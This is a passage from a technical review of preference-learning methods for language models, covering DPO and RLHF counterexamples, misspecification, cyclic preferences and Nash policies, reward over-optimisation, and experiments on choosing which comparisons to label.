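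| Greedy sampling, the rival to optimism | A KL penalty that is strong relative to the reward range | Plain online sampling does about as well as sampling with a bonus |
| Equilibrium: Nash learning, bilinear preferences | Known features determine preferences; the available responses vary in every feature direction | Where preferences cycle, the Nash policy holds its own against every rival, while a policy trained on single scores loses clearly to some |

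## Small problems where the right answer can be computed

When a problem has only a handful of possible responses, a computer can work out the optimal policy. Researchers mostly use such problems to look for counterexamples, since one counterexample refutes the claim that an algorithm always works. Simulations can also check a predicted rate, such as how quickly regret grows. But because the researchers choose the rewards, the data and the policy, neither kind of test shows how often a failure occurs in a real language model or how large it is.

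### A response that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, constructed the three-response example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce, where response 1 beats response 2 in the only comparison and the reference policy never gives response 3. If a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for responses 1 and 2, which the reference policy gives half the time each, then

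```
DPO loss  =  −log σ( β log(a / 0.5) − β log(b / 0.5) )
          =  −log σ( β log(a / b) )
          =  log( 1 + (b / a)^β )
```

The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, regardless of how much probability response 3 receives. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that puts 10% of its probability on response 1 and 90% on response 3.

Fitting RLHF's reward model to the same pair pushes r1 above r2, and the gap grows without limit if training continues. The fit leaves r3 undetermined, but response 3 has a reference probability of zero, so RLHF still puts all the probability on response 1 for any finite r3.

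Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach in this way also minimises the DPO loss, but their example shows that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF in this way. This happens only because of the exact zero. The next table instead uses a reference that gives response 3 a probability of 1% and the other two 49.5% each. It shows the probability that RLHF's optimum gives response 3 when response 1 has a reward of 1 and response 2 has a reward so low that its probability vanishes.

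| Reward of response 3 | Probability of response 3, β = 0.1 | Probability of response 3, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.4 | 52% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 5% |

The reward model was trained on no comparisons involving response 3, so any reward for that response fits the data. Every split of probability between responses 1 and 3 is therefore RLHF's optimum for some reward that fits. For example, putting 90% on response 3 at β = 0.1 requires a reward 0.61 points above that of response 1. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same set of possible solutions, and the result depends on which one training reaches. For RLHF, that depends on the score the reward model happens to give a response that appears in no comparison, and on the strength of the KL penalty.

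Whether DPO training reaches the bad solution depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. Suppose the policy keeps one number per response, called a logit, and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of that number. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the logits of responses 1 and 2, so gradient descent never changes the logit of response 3. Raising the first logit by 3 and lowering the second by 3 cuts response 3's probability from 1% to 0.1%. The bad solution exists for this simple policy, but ordinary training moves away from it. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on one pair can change the logit of a response outside that pair.

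Xu and colleagues test this in a slightly larger problem, with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy and reward model are small neural networks, each prompt has one correct response, and the random preference data cover only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the optimal policy because the KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates during training. These results come from one randomly generated dataset, so they don't give a failure rate. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports probability moving to responses outside the data. In real models, this problem depends on the size of the response space.

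### A policy with too few parameters

DPO can also fail when no comparisons are missing. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give DPO unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a reference policy that produces every response equally often. Training can still leave the policy worse than it was at the start, because the policy has too few parameters to represent every possible reward.

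Their argument is geometric. Every policy implies a reward for each response, β log(π/π_ref), and the full list of these rewards is a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and response. Changing the policy's parameters moves the point over a surface, which has at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it and ends with RLHF's policy. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the true reward is usually somewhere off the surface. DPO then settles on the point of the surface that minimises

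```
sum over pairs of   (number of comparisons)  ×  KL( true preference probability ‖ implied preference probability )
```

This amounts to projecting the true reward onto the surface, weighted by how often each pair is compared. Comparing one pair more often than the others changes which policy DPO learns, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't remove this effect.

In the toy example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Its implied reward for response 1 is βθ higher than for response 3 and 2βθ higher than for response 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets βθ to 1 to match their true reward gap. This makes θ positive, so the policy favours response 1 over the better response 2. The table gives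 the results at β = 10 for this and other mixes of comparisons.

| Training | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, only 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, only 2 against 3 | −0.20 | 27% | 40% | 33% | 1.07 | 0.94 |
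| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.04 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Training DPO only on comparisons of responses 1 and 3 lowers the average reward, which RLHF with an accurate reward model never does. Training it only on comparisons of responses 2 and 3 raises the average reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference that the penalty outweighs the gain. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO comes close to RLHF's optimum. It moves in the wrong direction only if comparisons of 1 with 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. DPO's original recipe samples both responses from the reference policy, which here would make all three kinds equally common. The failure therefore occurs only with data from another source, but developers often train on such data.

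DPO can go wrong in this example even though no policy in it has a coverage coefficient above 3. This is consistent with DPO's guarantee, which assumes that the policies under consideration include the optimal one, but it shows that good coverage can't replace that assumption.

Gopalan and colleagues use an algorithm called AuxDPO to correct the problem. When the penalty is strong and the policy stays close to its starting point, RLHF's solution in the toy example depends only on the gap between the rewards of responses 1 and 2, because a small change in θ moves probability between those two and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ to each implied reward, but only in ways that don't change RLHF's solution. In the example, δ must be equal for responses 1 and 2 and can take any value for response 3. Setting βθ to −0.5 and making δ 1.5 points higher for responses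 1 and 2 than for response 3 reproduces all three true reward gaps. Since the fit is exact, the numbers of comparisons no longer matter, and AuxDPO ends up with a θ of −0.05, as RLHF does.

For a language model, AuxDPO learns a δ for every response in the training data. The constraint requires the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model, each multiplied by its δ, to add up to zero. A large model has many more parameters than a batch has responses, so usually the only exact solution is to set every δ to zero. The program for large models instead penalises violations within each batch and stops δ from shrinking to zero, so its algorithm is looser than the one in the theorem.

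Gopalan and colleagues trained three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from subjects such as law and chemistry, and RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. In some runs, they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest. In others, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The next table gives the share of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. DPOP is another variant of DPO.

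| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A second measure was accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO did better than AuxDPO in one. When Qwen3 0.6B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model and AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

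These improvements are large, but they don't show that misspecification explains them. If it does, AuxDPO's advantage should be greatest when few of the parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues varied the trainable share of the network from 25% to 100%, with 20 random seeds per setting, and also tried training only the last block or a small adapter inside it. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the two most restricted settings, which fits this explanation. But the gains in the table come from training the whole network, where the theory predicts the least misspecification. The extra δ values may also help in another way, such as by absorbing labels that the model can't fit.

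### A reward that is not linear

The regret bounds for optimistic algorithms also assume that the learner can represent the true reward, usually as a weighted sum of known features. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when it can't. In each round the learner sees five options, each described by five random numbers between −1 and 1. It picks two and observes a winner drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The true reward is either 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ), where x is the option's features and θ is five hidden weights.

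Three of the algorithms assume a linear reward. LinDB-UCB adds an optimism bonus to its estimates, and LinDB-TS uses Thompson sampling, which draws random rewards from the range the data support and picks the option with the highest draw. The third, CoLSTIM, comes from earlier work on linear dueling bandits. Verma and colleagues compare these with their own two algorithms, NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, which estimate the reward with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 50 units. Both neural algorithms first choose the option with the highest estimated reward, then choose an opponent by optimism or Thompson sampling. Either method favours opponents that differ from the first option.

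Over 20 repetitions, the regret of the linear algorithms grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so their choices never got better on average. The neural algorithms had lower regret for both rewards. Verma and colleagues tuned the size of the exploration bonus for the linear algorithms and used the same value for the neural ones, so any advantage from tuning went to the linear algorithms. The neural algorithms' regret rose as the number of options or features increased from 5 to 25.

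The linear algorithms were unlikely to do well on these rewards. The squared reward is 2.5 whether x·θ is 0.5 or −0.5, so a linear score that rises towards one of these values must fall towards the other. The cosine reward has the same symmetry. With either reward, the best-fitting linear weights for randomly chosen pairs are all zero, which makes the learner's choices no better than chance. These rewards are therefore close to a worst case for linear algorithms, and a slightly curved reward would be a milder test.

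The outcome also depends on which features the learner gets. The squared reward is linear in the 15 products of two features, such as x1² and x1x2, so a linear algorithm given those products could learn it. For language models, theorists suggest taking the features from a pretrained network, and the reward might already be roughly linear in them. The simulation shows that a linear algorithm can fail completely with the wrong features, but it doesn't test whether a language model's features are wrong in this way.

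It is also a weak test of the theorem for the neural algorithms. The regret bound is proportional to κd̃√T, where κ is the largest value of 1/slope, as before, and d̃ is an effective dimension that measures how varied the options look to the network. The bound guarantees that regret per round will shrink only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. The proof also requires a very wide network and rewards between −1 and 1. The neural algorithms did learn, but the theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the squared reward averages about 5.6 and can reach 250, and the network has only 50 units per layer.

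### Preferences that go in a circle

In all of these problems, each response has a true score. With a group of raters, there may be no set of scores that matches the majority's preferences, even if each rater is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. By two votes to one, response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1. The example does not show how often such cycles occur in real preference data.

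Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference between two scores, so going round the circle they must add up to zero:

```
(r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) = 0
```

Here each of the three log-odds is log 2, and they add up to about 2.08. The closest fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Because the scores are equal, RLHF returns the reference policy unchanged.

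The Nash policy follows from a short calculation. If a policy gives the responses probabilities p1, p2 and p3, each response's chance of beating it is

```
response 1:  1/2 + (p2 − p3)/6
response 2:  1/2 + (p3 − p1)/6
response 3:  1/2 + (p1 − p2)/6
```

No response can win more than half the time against a Nash policy. This requires p2 ≤ p3, p3 ≤ p1 and p1 ≤ p2, which is possible only if all three are equal, so the only Nash policy is uniform. Against any other policy, some response wins more than half the time. For example, response 3 wins 53% of the time against a policy with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

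Training may still fail to reach the uniform policy. A natural method is to run IPO repeatedly, with the current policy as both the opponent and the new reference. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(w/β), where w is the response's chance of beating the current policy, and normalises the result. The table shows this process at β = 0.1.

| Rounds | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Best opponent's win rate |
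|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53% (response 3) |
| 2 | 44% | 10% | 46% | 56% (response 3) |
| 4 | 6% | 18% | 76% | 62% (response 2) |
| 6 | 1% | 80% | 19% | 60% (response 1) |

Each update moves the policy toward whichever response beats it, so the policy spirals away from the equilibrium. A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it, because the KL divergence of the policy from the uniform policy increases in every round.

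In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran several published algorithms on a game with three responses. Iterative IPO and a related method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), failed to converge. In theory, the average of their policies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but using that average would mean keeping the language model from every round in service at once. Nash-MD and a similar algorithm, INPO, are designed to converge, but to the equilibrium of a game that penalises distance from the reference policy. With the 50-30-20 policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium of the rock-paper-scissors example is about 46%, 24% and 30%. Response 3 beats that policy 54% of the time, so the policy is no harder to beat than the reference.

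Iterative methods thus face a trade-off. A fixed reference holds the policy in place but pulls it away from the true equilibrium, and a reference that follows the policy can let it spiral. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives the exact point at which iterative IPO becomes unstable near the uniform policy. The policy oscillates if

```
α² + a²λ² / (3β²)  >  1
```

Here a is the amount by which each winning probability exceeds one half, λ is the share of responses that come from the current policy during data collection, and α is how closely the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for complete replacement every round. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a is 1/6. If all the responses come from the current policy, training becomes unstable once α exceeds about 0.27 at β = 0.1, or about 0.995 at β = 1. Complete replacement is unstable at any β. DPO has an instability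 similar to IPO's.

COMAL, proposed by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, also replaces the reference, but only after solving the penalised game for the current one. It was the only algorithm in their simulation to reach the true equilibrium. They prove that replacing the reference never moves the policy further from the equilibrium, provided that COMAL solves each penalised game exactly and the equilibrium uses every response the starting model can give. For the penalised game itself, they prove that the remaining KL divergence shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and the largest step the theorem allows, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per step, so halving the divergence takes at most about 70 steps. A three-response simulation can check this rate directly.

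Another algorithm, from *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), reaches the penalised equilibrium at a similar kind of rate without solving one game inside another. Its proof covers policies that store a separate number for each response, so it does not apply to neural networks.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on UltraFeedback, with up to 42 rounds for the iterative algorithms. COMAL's policy won more than half of its comparisons against the policies trained with DPO, iterative IPO and INPO. These wins don't establish that it is a Nash policy, which must win at least half of its comparisons against every possible opponent, because nobody can check every opponent for a real language model.

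## Language models trained against a simulated judge

Researchers cannot compute the best policy for a real language model, so many experiments measure true quality with a simulated judge. The judge is usually a large reward model that replaces the human labellers. The algorithm being tested learns from the judge's labels but does not have access to the scores used to produce them.

In a typical experiment, the model under training writes two responses to a prompt and the judge scores both. The preference label is usually drawn at random, with probabilities given by applying the Bradley–Terry model to the two scores. The algorithm trains on many of these labels, and the judge then scores the trained model's responses to new prompts. Querying the judge costs little, so researchers can repeat this measurement throughout training and see when true quality, as defined by the judge, stops rising.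 With human raters, each measurement would require another round of paid comparisons.

Researchers have used this design to study over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, and to measure how many fewer labels an algorithm needs when it selects which comparisons to have labelled.

### How true quality falls as the learned score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimised a policy against the learned scores. They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. In both cases the judge's score rose at first, reached a peak and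 then fell, while the learned score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the results:

```
best-of-n sampling:      gain in true score = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning:  gain in true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of KL( π ‖ π_ref )
```

The constant a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, reinforcement learning improves the true score by 1.8 points at a KL divergence of 20. The gain is 1.35 points at a divergence of 64 and zero at 148. Larger reward models and more labels delayed the fall.

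Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was much like stopping training early. This fits Huang and colleagues' later argument that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend on their training settings.

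DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO, IPO and a third direct method to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 graded the results. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell, often within the first pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Theorists gave IPO a fixed target for the log-ratio difference to stop the policy from drifting without limit, but IPO's win rates still fell.

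### Tests of pessimistic and robust methods

Pessimistic algorithms should reduce this fall. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same summarisation task, using a model with about 1 billion parameters and a language model as the judge of win rate. With the stronger of two penalties, the two methods performed about equally after one pass through the data, and χPO moved ahead as training continued. With a penalty ten times weaker, DPO's win rate fell almost to zero while χPO's stayed near 50%. The theory predicts this pattern, since χPO's extra penalty should matter most when the KL penalty has little effect. But the practical benefit is smaller than the largest gap suggests, because a developer can avoid most of DPO's decline by using the stronger penalty and stopping after one pass.

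Liu and colleagues tested their version of pessimism, DPO with an added imitation loss, on the training recipes of two released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The first recipe uses the UltraFeedback dataset, and the second uses a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. They report that their method outperformed DPO with both recipes, on prompts like those in training and on two chat benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Under plain DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell substantially during training, and the imitation loss greatly reduced this fall.

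The second result is weak evidence for the theorem. The imitation loss directly increases the probability of preferred responses, so it would have this effect even if the argument about adversarial reward functions were wrong. The experiments also had no simulated judge to track true quality, so they can't show whether the gains came from less over-optimisation or from imitating good answers.

A third approach tries to make training less sensitive to noisy labels and to a reward model that can't represent the true reward. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call their method variance-reduced preference optimisation, or VRPO. It first fits an auxiliary model that predicts which response wins. It then adds two terms to an existing loss, such as DPO's:

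```
VRPO loss  =  DPO loss on the observed label
              −  DPO loss that the auxiliary model expects on the same pair
              +  average DPO loss that it expects on new pairs from the reference policy
```

If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the two extra terms cancel on average, so they do not change the training objective. In a finite dataset, they reduce noise. If a dataset happens to contain unusually many pairs with a large difference in quality, the second term subtracts most of the effect of that excess, and the third adds back what a typical set of pairs would give. The new pairs used in the third term need no labels, because the auxiliary model predicts their labels.

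Ye and colleagues tested this on a task where the true score is known. The model had to write positive continuations for the openings of 25,000 IMDb film reviews. A fine-tuned model wrote two continuations per prompt, a sentiment classifier scored them, and the researchers used those scores to sample preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model. The same classifier then scored the trained policies on 25,000 other reviews, with a maximum possible average of 1.

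| Auxiliary model | Reference policy | VRPO's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | about 0.95 |
| One correct, one wrong | (either way round) | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| Wrong | Wrong | below 0.8 |

The pattern matches a theorem that VRPO has the right target if either the auxiliary model or the reference policy is correct. VRPO also scored higher than DPO when it built the auxiliary model using only DPO's estimated reward. With β at 0.1, VRPO generally achieved higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, including when DPO used a β of 0.05 or 0.02, so its advantage didn't come only from moving further from the reference policy.

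This advantage over DPO is larger than the theory predicts if DPO's model of the reward is correct. Ye and colleagues prove that the methods then perform equally well with enough data, and the labels here did follow the Bradley–Terry model. They suspect that DPO's policy couldn't represent the classifier's score, and they show that the preference probabilities DPO learned were far from the true ones. This would be another case of the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe. The labels may also have been unusually noisy, in which case a method that reduces noise could help more. If the classifier's scores run from 0 to 1 and went into the Bradley–Terry formula unscaled, even the best continuation would beat the worst only 73% of the time.

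With human labels and a GPT model as judge, VRPO's responses to dialogue prompts beat DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO beat Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, 53% to 64% of the time. The gains were smaller on Reddit summaries, where Ye and colleagues had only an approximate copy of the policy that wrote the labelled responses. The smaller gains are consistent with VRPO's reliance on a known reference policy.

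### A tenfold saving in labels

In the largest experiment on exploration, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model against a judge built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge had learned from human comparisons, and its labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. The team trained on 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation. They used another 1,000 prompts to choose settings and a further 1,000 to measure the final win rate against the starting model.

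The four algorithms differed in how they collected labels and how often they updated the models.

| Algorithm | Source of the labelled pairs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model writes all of them | Reward model first, then the policy |
| Periodic RLHF | A policy that changes every 25,600 labels | Both models start again each time, using all labels so far |
| Online RLHF | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Both models change after every 64 labels |
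| Information-directed exploration | The most informative pair out of 16 from the current policy | As in online RLHF, plus an estimate of uncertainty |

To find the most informative pair, the last algorithm adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which scores responses separately. Part of each network keeps its random starting values, and the rest is trained on the labels. The networks' scores tend to be similar for kinds of responses that appear in many comparisons and to differ for unfamiliar ones. Together, the networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

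Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the algorithm asks the judge about the pair whose predictions vary the most. The variance is 0.16 if half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, but zero if they all predict 50%. The algorithm therefore selects comparisons that would settle a disagreement between the networks, rather than any comparison with an uncertain outcome.

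In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since the judge's choice between them would do little to show which answer is right. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Win rates measured on 1,000 prompts have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. Where the offline curve is nearly flat, even an error this small could noticeably change the estimate of how many labels offline RLHF needs to reach the same win rate.

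### What the saving came from

The tenfold figure compares the complete algorithm with offline RLHF, so it combines the effects of several changes. Asghari and colleagues plot the effect of each change but don't report how many labels each one saves.

The effect of the exploration rule is the easiest to isolate. Online RLHF and information-directed exploration update their models in nearly the same way and differ mainly in whether they choose the labelled pair at random or by uncertainty. Information-directed exploration also has a larger final layer in its reward model, but the same layer didn't improve the other algorithms. Its higher win rate is therefore good evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty helps under this judge.

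Offline and online RLHF differ in more than when the labels are collected. In offline RLHF, the policy learns from two random responses to each prompt, while in online RLHF it also learns from the responses with the highest and lowest learned scores among 16, and trains on an additional batch of prompts at each step. These differences could speed up learning even if the labels came from a fixed model. However, the offline algorithm had one advantage that it wouldn't have in normal use. Asghari and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate according to the judge, which protects it from the worst over-optimisation.

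Online training also needed a change that the paper calls an affirmative nudge. The policy learns from a signal for each response in a pair:

```
signal for y1 compared with y2  =  P( y1 preferred to y2 )  −  1/2  +  ε
```

A positive signal makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives the better response a 60% chance of winning, the signals are +0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge, ε. Adding an ε of 0.02, chosen here for illustration, changes them to +0.12 and −0.08. Without the nudge, the win rate of online RLHF rose and then collapsed. Saving an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both led to a lower win rate than the nudge did.

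It is unclear why adding the same constant to every signal helps. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant would not change the average update. The benefit probably comes from differences between the real program and that ideal. For example, the program chooses only among the five most likely tokens at each step, so the constant may keep probability from shifting to tokens that the program never samples. The constant resembles Liu and colleagues' imitation loss, since both raise the probability of responses instead of only moving it from losing responses to winning ones, but no comparable theorem supports the constant.

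Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than online RLHF with a reward model. This suggests that part of the saving comes from using the reward model to score many responses that the judge never evaluates. The paper doesn't describe how much the direct methods were tuned, so the result doesn't show that such methods are worse in general.

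These results support the broad idea that uncertainty can guide the choice of comparisons, but they don't test the proofs about optimism. An optimistic algorithm favours responses that might be very good, while the rule here favours disagreement between the networks, whether or not the responses are likely to be good.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of offline RLHF and information-directed exploration:

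```
win rate with n labels  =  1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)
```

The constants a and b differ between the two algorithms. According to the fitted curves, exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. But the largest offline run used 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels.

The result is sensitive to the exponents. A saving that grows from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at 1 million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230 times. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would be undefined. Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du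 and colleagues, 2024), in which large increases in preference data brought little improvement.

Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. Asghari and colleagues leave out the values of ε and the penalty weight, use prompts from an internal collection, and write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. However, choosing pairs by disagreement is simple enough to test elsewhere, and similar rules have had mixed results.

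### When random pairs work as well

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine ways of choosing response pairs. For each prompt, 30 openly available models from 12 families each wrote a response. Most of the methods then picked two responses for labelling, and an ensemble of small networks estimated the quality of the responses and the uncertainty of each estimate. A language model judge rated every response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average won.

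The resulting datasets, with about 60,000 pairs each, were used to train separate copies of Tülu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained with DPO and tested on four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. Another was trained as a reward model and tested on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points out of 100.

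| How the pair is chosen | Average gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that are probably good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB: a strong response and its toughest rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS: one response that is probably good, one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
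| DeltaQwen: a large Qwen model's response over a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all come from the theory of dueling bandits. After DPO, all three did worse than random selection by more than the 0.8 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found high-quality responses, as their theory predicts, but they therefore often compared two strong answers, and DPO learned little from such pairs. Regret bounds concern the quality of the responses chosen during learning, not the quality of the model trained on the resulting data, which is what a developer cares about.

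InfoMax uses a rule close to the one that worked for Asghari and colleagues. Both select pairs whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, and both measure uncertainty with an ensemble. One likely reason the results differ is how the labels were used. Asghari and colleagues used them to improve a reward model, which then scored many new responses from the current policy. Melikidze and colleagues used InfoMax's pairs directly in DPO, which learns only from the responses in the dataset. When they trained a reward model instead, InfoMax scored 1.9 points above random selection, just under the 2 points that they count as significant for that benchmark. The advantage of uncertain comparisons may therefore depend on training a reward model that can generalize to other responses. The experiments also differ in their judges and sources of responses, so this explanation needs a direct test.

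Melikidze and colleagues propose two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which aim to select pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The researchers base their claim that one-sixth of the data is enough on this result. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model chooses the better of two answers, though DRTS also led on the other three benchmarks.

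DeltaQwen did best after DPO and used no labels. It assumes that Qwen 3 32B gives a better response than Qwen 3 0.6B, as the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 did. Its success suggests that most of the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB after DPO come from a clear difference in quality between the paired responses rather than from reducing uncertainty. But DeltaQwen's pairs were far worse than randomly selected ones for training a reward model, and DeltaQwen also did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or with SimPO, another direct alignment algorithm. Random selection did well with IPO and SimPO, but only with the large datasets. The best way to choose pairs therefore depends on the algorithm that will use them.

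The savings are in labels rather than computing, because each prompt still needs responses from 30 models. To compare the methods, Melikidze and colleagues also had the judge score all of these responses in advance.

### Asking about close contests

Zhao and Jun (2026) propose a different selection rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a collection, and they argue that many algorithms waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward difference of 2, with a margin of error of 1.5, and another has an estimated difference of 0.2, with a margin of 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but the true difference is almost certainly positive. The second pair's true difference could have either sign, so labeling that pair is more useful.

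The simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result for labeling. The values here are −0.5 and 0.4, so it selects the second pair. A method that uses only the margin of error would select the first.

Zhao and Jun tested this on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. They used a fixed Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters to turn each response into a list of features, and learned only a linear reward on those features, which is close to the setting of the proofs. The algorithm chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

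The new rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out human choices than five alternatives, including random selection. The ranking of the methods depended on the number of labels. The older D-optimal design, which spreads the labels across the features, did well at first but improved little later. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated difference, improved slowly at first but eventually became almost as accurate as the new rule.

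Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two independent reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, graded the choices. The new rule did better than every alternative at all three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. The reported percentages can also make small improvements look large. For example, if the chosen responses score 0.55 points above a random response instead of 0.50, this counts as a 10% gain.

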